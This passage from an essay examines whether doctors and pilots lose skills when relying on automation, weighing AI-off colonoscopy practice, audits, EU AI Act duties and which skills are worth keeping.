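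An FAA advisory committee lists three accidents (Colgan Air 3407, Air France 447 and Asiana 214) in which US investigators or others found that crews had failed to notice and respond to a critical change in the flight path. The committee also blames airlines' inadequate policies and poor training. These accidents give regulators a strong reason to want better monitoring, but they don't show that training improves it.

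Casner and colleagues doubt whether people can become much better at monitoring, because people struggle to keep their thoughts on a system that seldom fails. The New York simulation supports this doubt, since pilots' minds wandered much more often when neither pilot was operating the automation. Giving the monitoring pilot a task, such as making an estimate before each descent, may therefore work better than asking for more vigilance. It would not solve the problem completely, because monitoring pilots already have altitude calls to make, and those in Casner and Schooler's *Vigilance impossible* missed a quarter of them.

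### Colonoscopies with the AI off

In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues recommend "deliberate AI-off practice", periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have AI-off sessions, formal competence tests, and teaching on early cancers and serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas.

The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence that scheduled practice without AI would preserve doctors' skill. The Polish doctors were already doing about half of their colonoscopies without AI, which is probably more practice than any hospital would schedule. If AI lowered their adenoma detection rate anyway, that much unaided work did not prevent the decline. If something else lowered it, the study provides no reason to schedule unaided practice. The Yokohama doctors also alternated between working with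 and without AI and showed no decline, but they might have kept their skill without any unaided work.

AI-off sessions make most sense if doctors lose ability through lack of practice, and less if they have only become less careful.

The sessions also have a cost if computer-aided detection (CADe) helps patients:

patients whose adenomas go unfound = colonoscopies without CADe × the gain in ADR from CADe.

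Suppose a doctor performs 500 colonoscopies a year and does 50 of them without CADe. The cost depends on which estimate of the gain is right:

| Estimate of the gain | Gain in ADR | Extra patients missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled randomised trials | 8 points | 4 |
| US veterans' hospitals | 4.9 points | 2 or 3 |
| Seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | 0.7 points | About 1 every 3 years |

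Few of these patients would develop cancer as a result. At about seven interval cancers per 10,000 patient-years, roughly the middle of the range that Corley found, 50 patients would have about 0.35 cancers over ten years. If an eight-point gain in ADR prevented a fifth of those, the doctor's sessions would cause about one extra cancer every 14 years. The true number is probably lower, because most of the adenomas that CADe adds are small.

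Whether the practice is worth four missed patients a year depends on when the doctor needs the skill. Suppose that the doctor's unaided ADR would otherwise fall by six percentage points, as in Poland, and that the sessions prevent the whole decline. If the doctor needed the skill only when CADe was unavailable, that would have to happen in about 67 other colonoscopies a year for the sessions to prevent as many misses as they cause. That is unlikely in a hospital that uses CADe routinely.

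The same skill may also help the doctor find adenomas that the software leaves unmarked. In that case, preventing a fall of just 0.9 points in the other 450 colonoscopies would be enough for the sessions to break even. The case for AI-off practice therefore depends less on breakdowns than on whether it improves doctors' work with the AI on. The colonoscopy studies have not tested whether it does.

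Practising without CADe puts patients at greater risk of a missed adenoma when the endoscopist is a trainee than when they are experienced. In the Hong Kong trial, CADe raised trainees' adenoma detection rate by 13 percentage points, so 50 colonoscopies without it would mean six or seven more patients with unfound adenomas. A hospital could avoid many of these misses by showing the software's marks only to the supervisor, who could point out a polyp once the trainee had clearly missed it. This would also give the trainee feedback.

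#### Practising on recordings

Simulation avoids the risk to patients. Each year, a doctor could watch recordings of 50 colonoscope withdrawals with the software's marks hidden, then see which adenomas they had missed. At six to eight minutes each, the recordings would take five to seven hours. The hospital could include some in which the software had missed an adenoma, so that doctors practised catching its errors.

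Doctors watching a recording do not practise steering the tube or exposing the bowel wall, but they do both in every colonoscopy anyway. A more serious weakness is that doctors may search harder in an exercise than at the end of a long day, so the sessions could maintain their ability without changing how carefully they examine patients.

### Separate audits and judging before the AI does

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit doctors' performance separately with and without AI. An audit doesn't preserve skill by itself, but it could reveal a decline that good results with AI would hide.

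Comparing adenoma detection rates (ADRs) with and without AI would work better for departments than for individual doctors. If a doctor with an ADR of about 28% performs 50 unaided colonoscopies a year, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Twenty such doctors would perform 1,000 a year, which reduces the margin to about three points, or somewhat more because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. The hospital would also need to choose the AI-off days at random, because if doctors turned the software off mainly for straightforward patients, the two rates would differ for reasons unrelated to skill. Neither rate would measure how well doctors reject the software's wrong marks, so the hospital would need to test that using images with known errors.

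Doctors can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They then practise the whole task on every patient, and the patient still gets the AI's help. The main drawback is that this takes more time.

This is easy to arrange for a mammogram or a written case but harder in colonoscopy, where the software marks polyps while the doctor is still searching. In Troya's video experiment, the software typically marked a polyp nearly two seconds before viewers working without it reacted. Delaying the mark by two or three seconds might help by giving doctors a chance to find the polyp first, but the polyp could leave the screen before the mark appeared.

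Judging a case before seeing the computer's answer also does not guarantee full effort. In Du-Crow's experiment, people searched less of an image when they knew the computer's prompts would follow. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing", which makes people think a case through before they accept a machine's answer. They say behavioural research suggests it might help restore critical thinking. Even if it does, researchers would still have to test whether doctors who work this way for years keep more of their unaided skill.

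### Training standards, hospital policies and EU law

Professional societies have started to develop training standards for work with AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov wrote in December 2025 that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy was among those preparing guidelines for training endoscopists, but that there was little evidence to base them on. A curriculum can require trainees to reach a set standard without CADe either before they start using it or while they are using it. The small studies of trainees so far don't show which approach is better.

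In October 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that hospitals were also introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) describes how Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Its president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Vetting tools could protect trainees from never-skilling, but hospitals would need to test trainees' unaided work to know whether it had.

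Van de Sande and colleagues want training to cover hospitals' duties under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Organisations that use high-risk AI must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Makers must design it so that overseers can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. High-risk AI includes medical devices that need outside approval. The duties do not yet apply to these devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

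A broader duty that took effect in February 2025 required organisations to make sure that staff who use AI know enough about it. The Commission has proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage staff training on AI.

The Act does not require overseers to practise without the machine or to pass a test of unaided skill. A hospital could therefore meet its duties with a course about AI, which would not give doctors practice in finding adenomas. Such a course was also not enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors.

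### Skills that people can let go

Keeping every old skill would waste time that people could spend learning new ones. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports an example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio. He used to worry that younger surgeons trained in laparoscopic (keyhole) and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen to fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

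This is a good argument against assuming that every lost skill harms patients, but it is one surgeon's recollection and refers to "many" complications, not all. Patients who needed open surgery during those 15 or 20 years still depended on someone who could do it. Keyhole surgery also differs from CADe because a surgeon who runs into heavy bleeding knows at once that the method is failing and can call a colleague, whereas an endoscopist gets no signal when the software misses an adenoma.

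Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked at the same event which skills clinicians need to retain. Van de Sande and colleagues offer the start of an answer, which is to preserve what people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". One more condition is necessary, because practice is of little use against errors that the person could never detect. A skill is worth keeping if the machine can be absent, degraded or wrong in ways that the person could detect, and if the skill would help them respond. Applied to some of the tasks in aviation and medicine, the test gives these results:

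| Skill | How the machine can fail | Could the person tell? | Who should keep the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying an approach | The autopilot disconnects | Yes, at once | Every pilot |
| Comparing instruments | A fault triggers no warning | Yes, if they check | Every pilot |
| Tuning radio beacons | The flight management computer fails | Yes | Pilots who rely on beacons as a backup |
| Finding adenomas | CADe leaves one unmarked | Yes, if it is on the screen | Every endoscopist |
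| Open abdominal surgery | A keyhole operation runs into trouble | Usually | Enough surgeons to have one on call |
| Estimating how often a sepsis alert is wrong | It misses most cases | Not from one doctor's patients | Staff who can analyse hospital records |

The test separates a technique from the understanding behind it. Airlines could reasonably let pilots forget how to tune a radio beacon if the aircraft has other backups. Pilots would still need to know where they are and what comes next, and most errors in the Memphis navigation test involved this knowledge.

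The time available to take over also matters. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to take over immediately, so every pilot needs to be able to fly manually. If CADe breaks down, a hospital can often postpone a routine colonoscopy or give it to a doctor with a high unaided ADR. But if the software misses an adenoma while it is running, only the doctor doing the examination has a chance to notice it.

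The test is hardest to apply to diagnosis, where AI may be right much more often than the doctor. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises the physicians Parsons and Rodman's argument that doctors must remain accountable for treatment even if AI surpasses them at diagnosis. In their view, a doctor has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome.

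That would justify keeping the skills of examining patients, finding out what matters to them and judging whether a treatment suits them. It is a weaker reason to make every doctor practise diagnosing the rarest diseases unaided. But doctors would still need enough diagnostic skill to recognise when a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit the patient and to order a test that could rule it out. Otherwise they would be accountable for mistakes they had no means of preventing.
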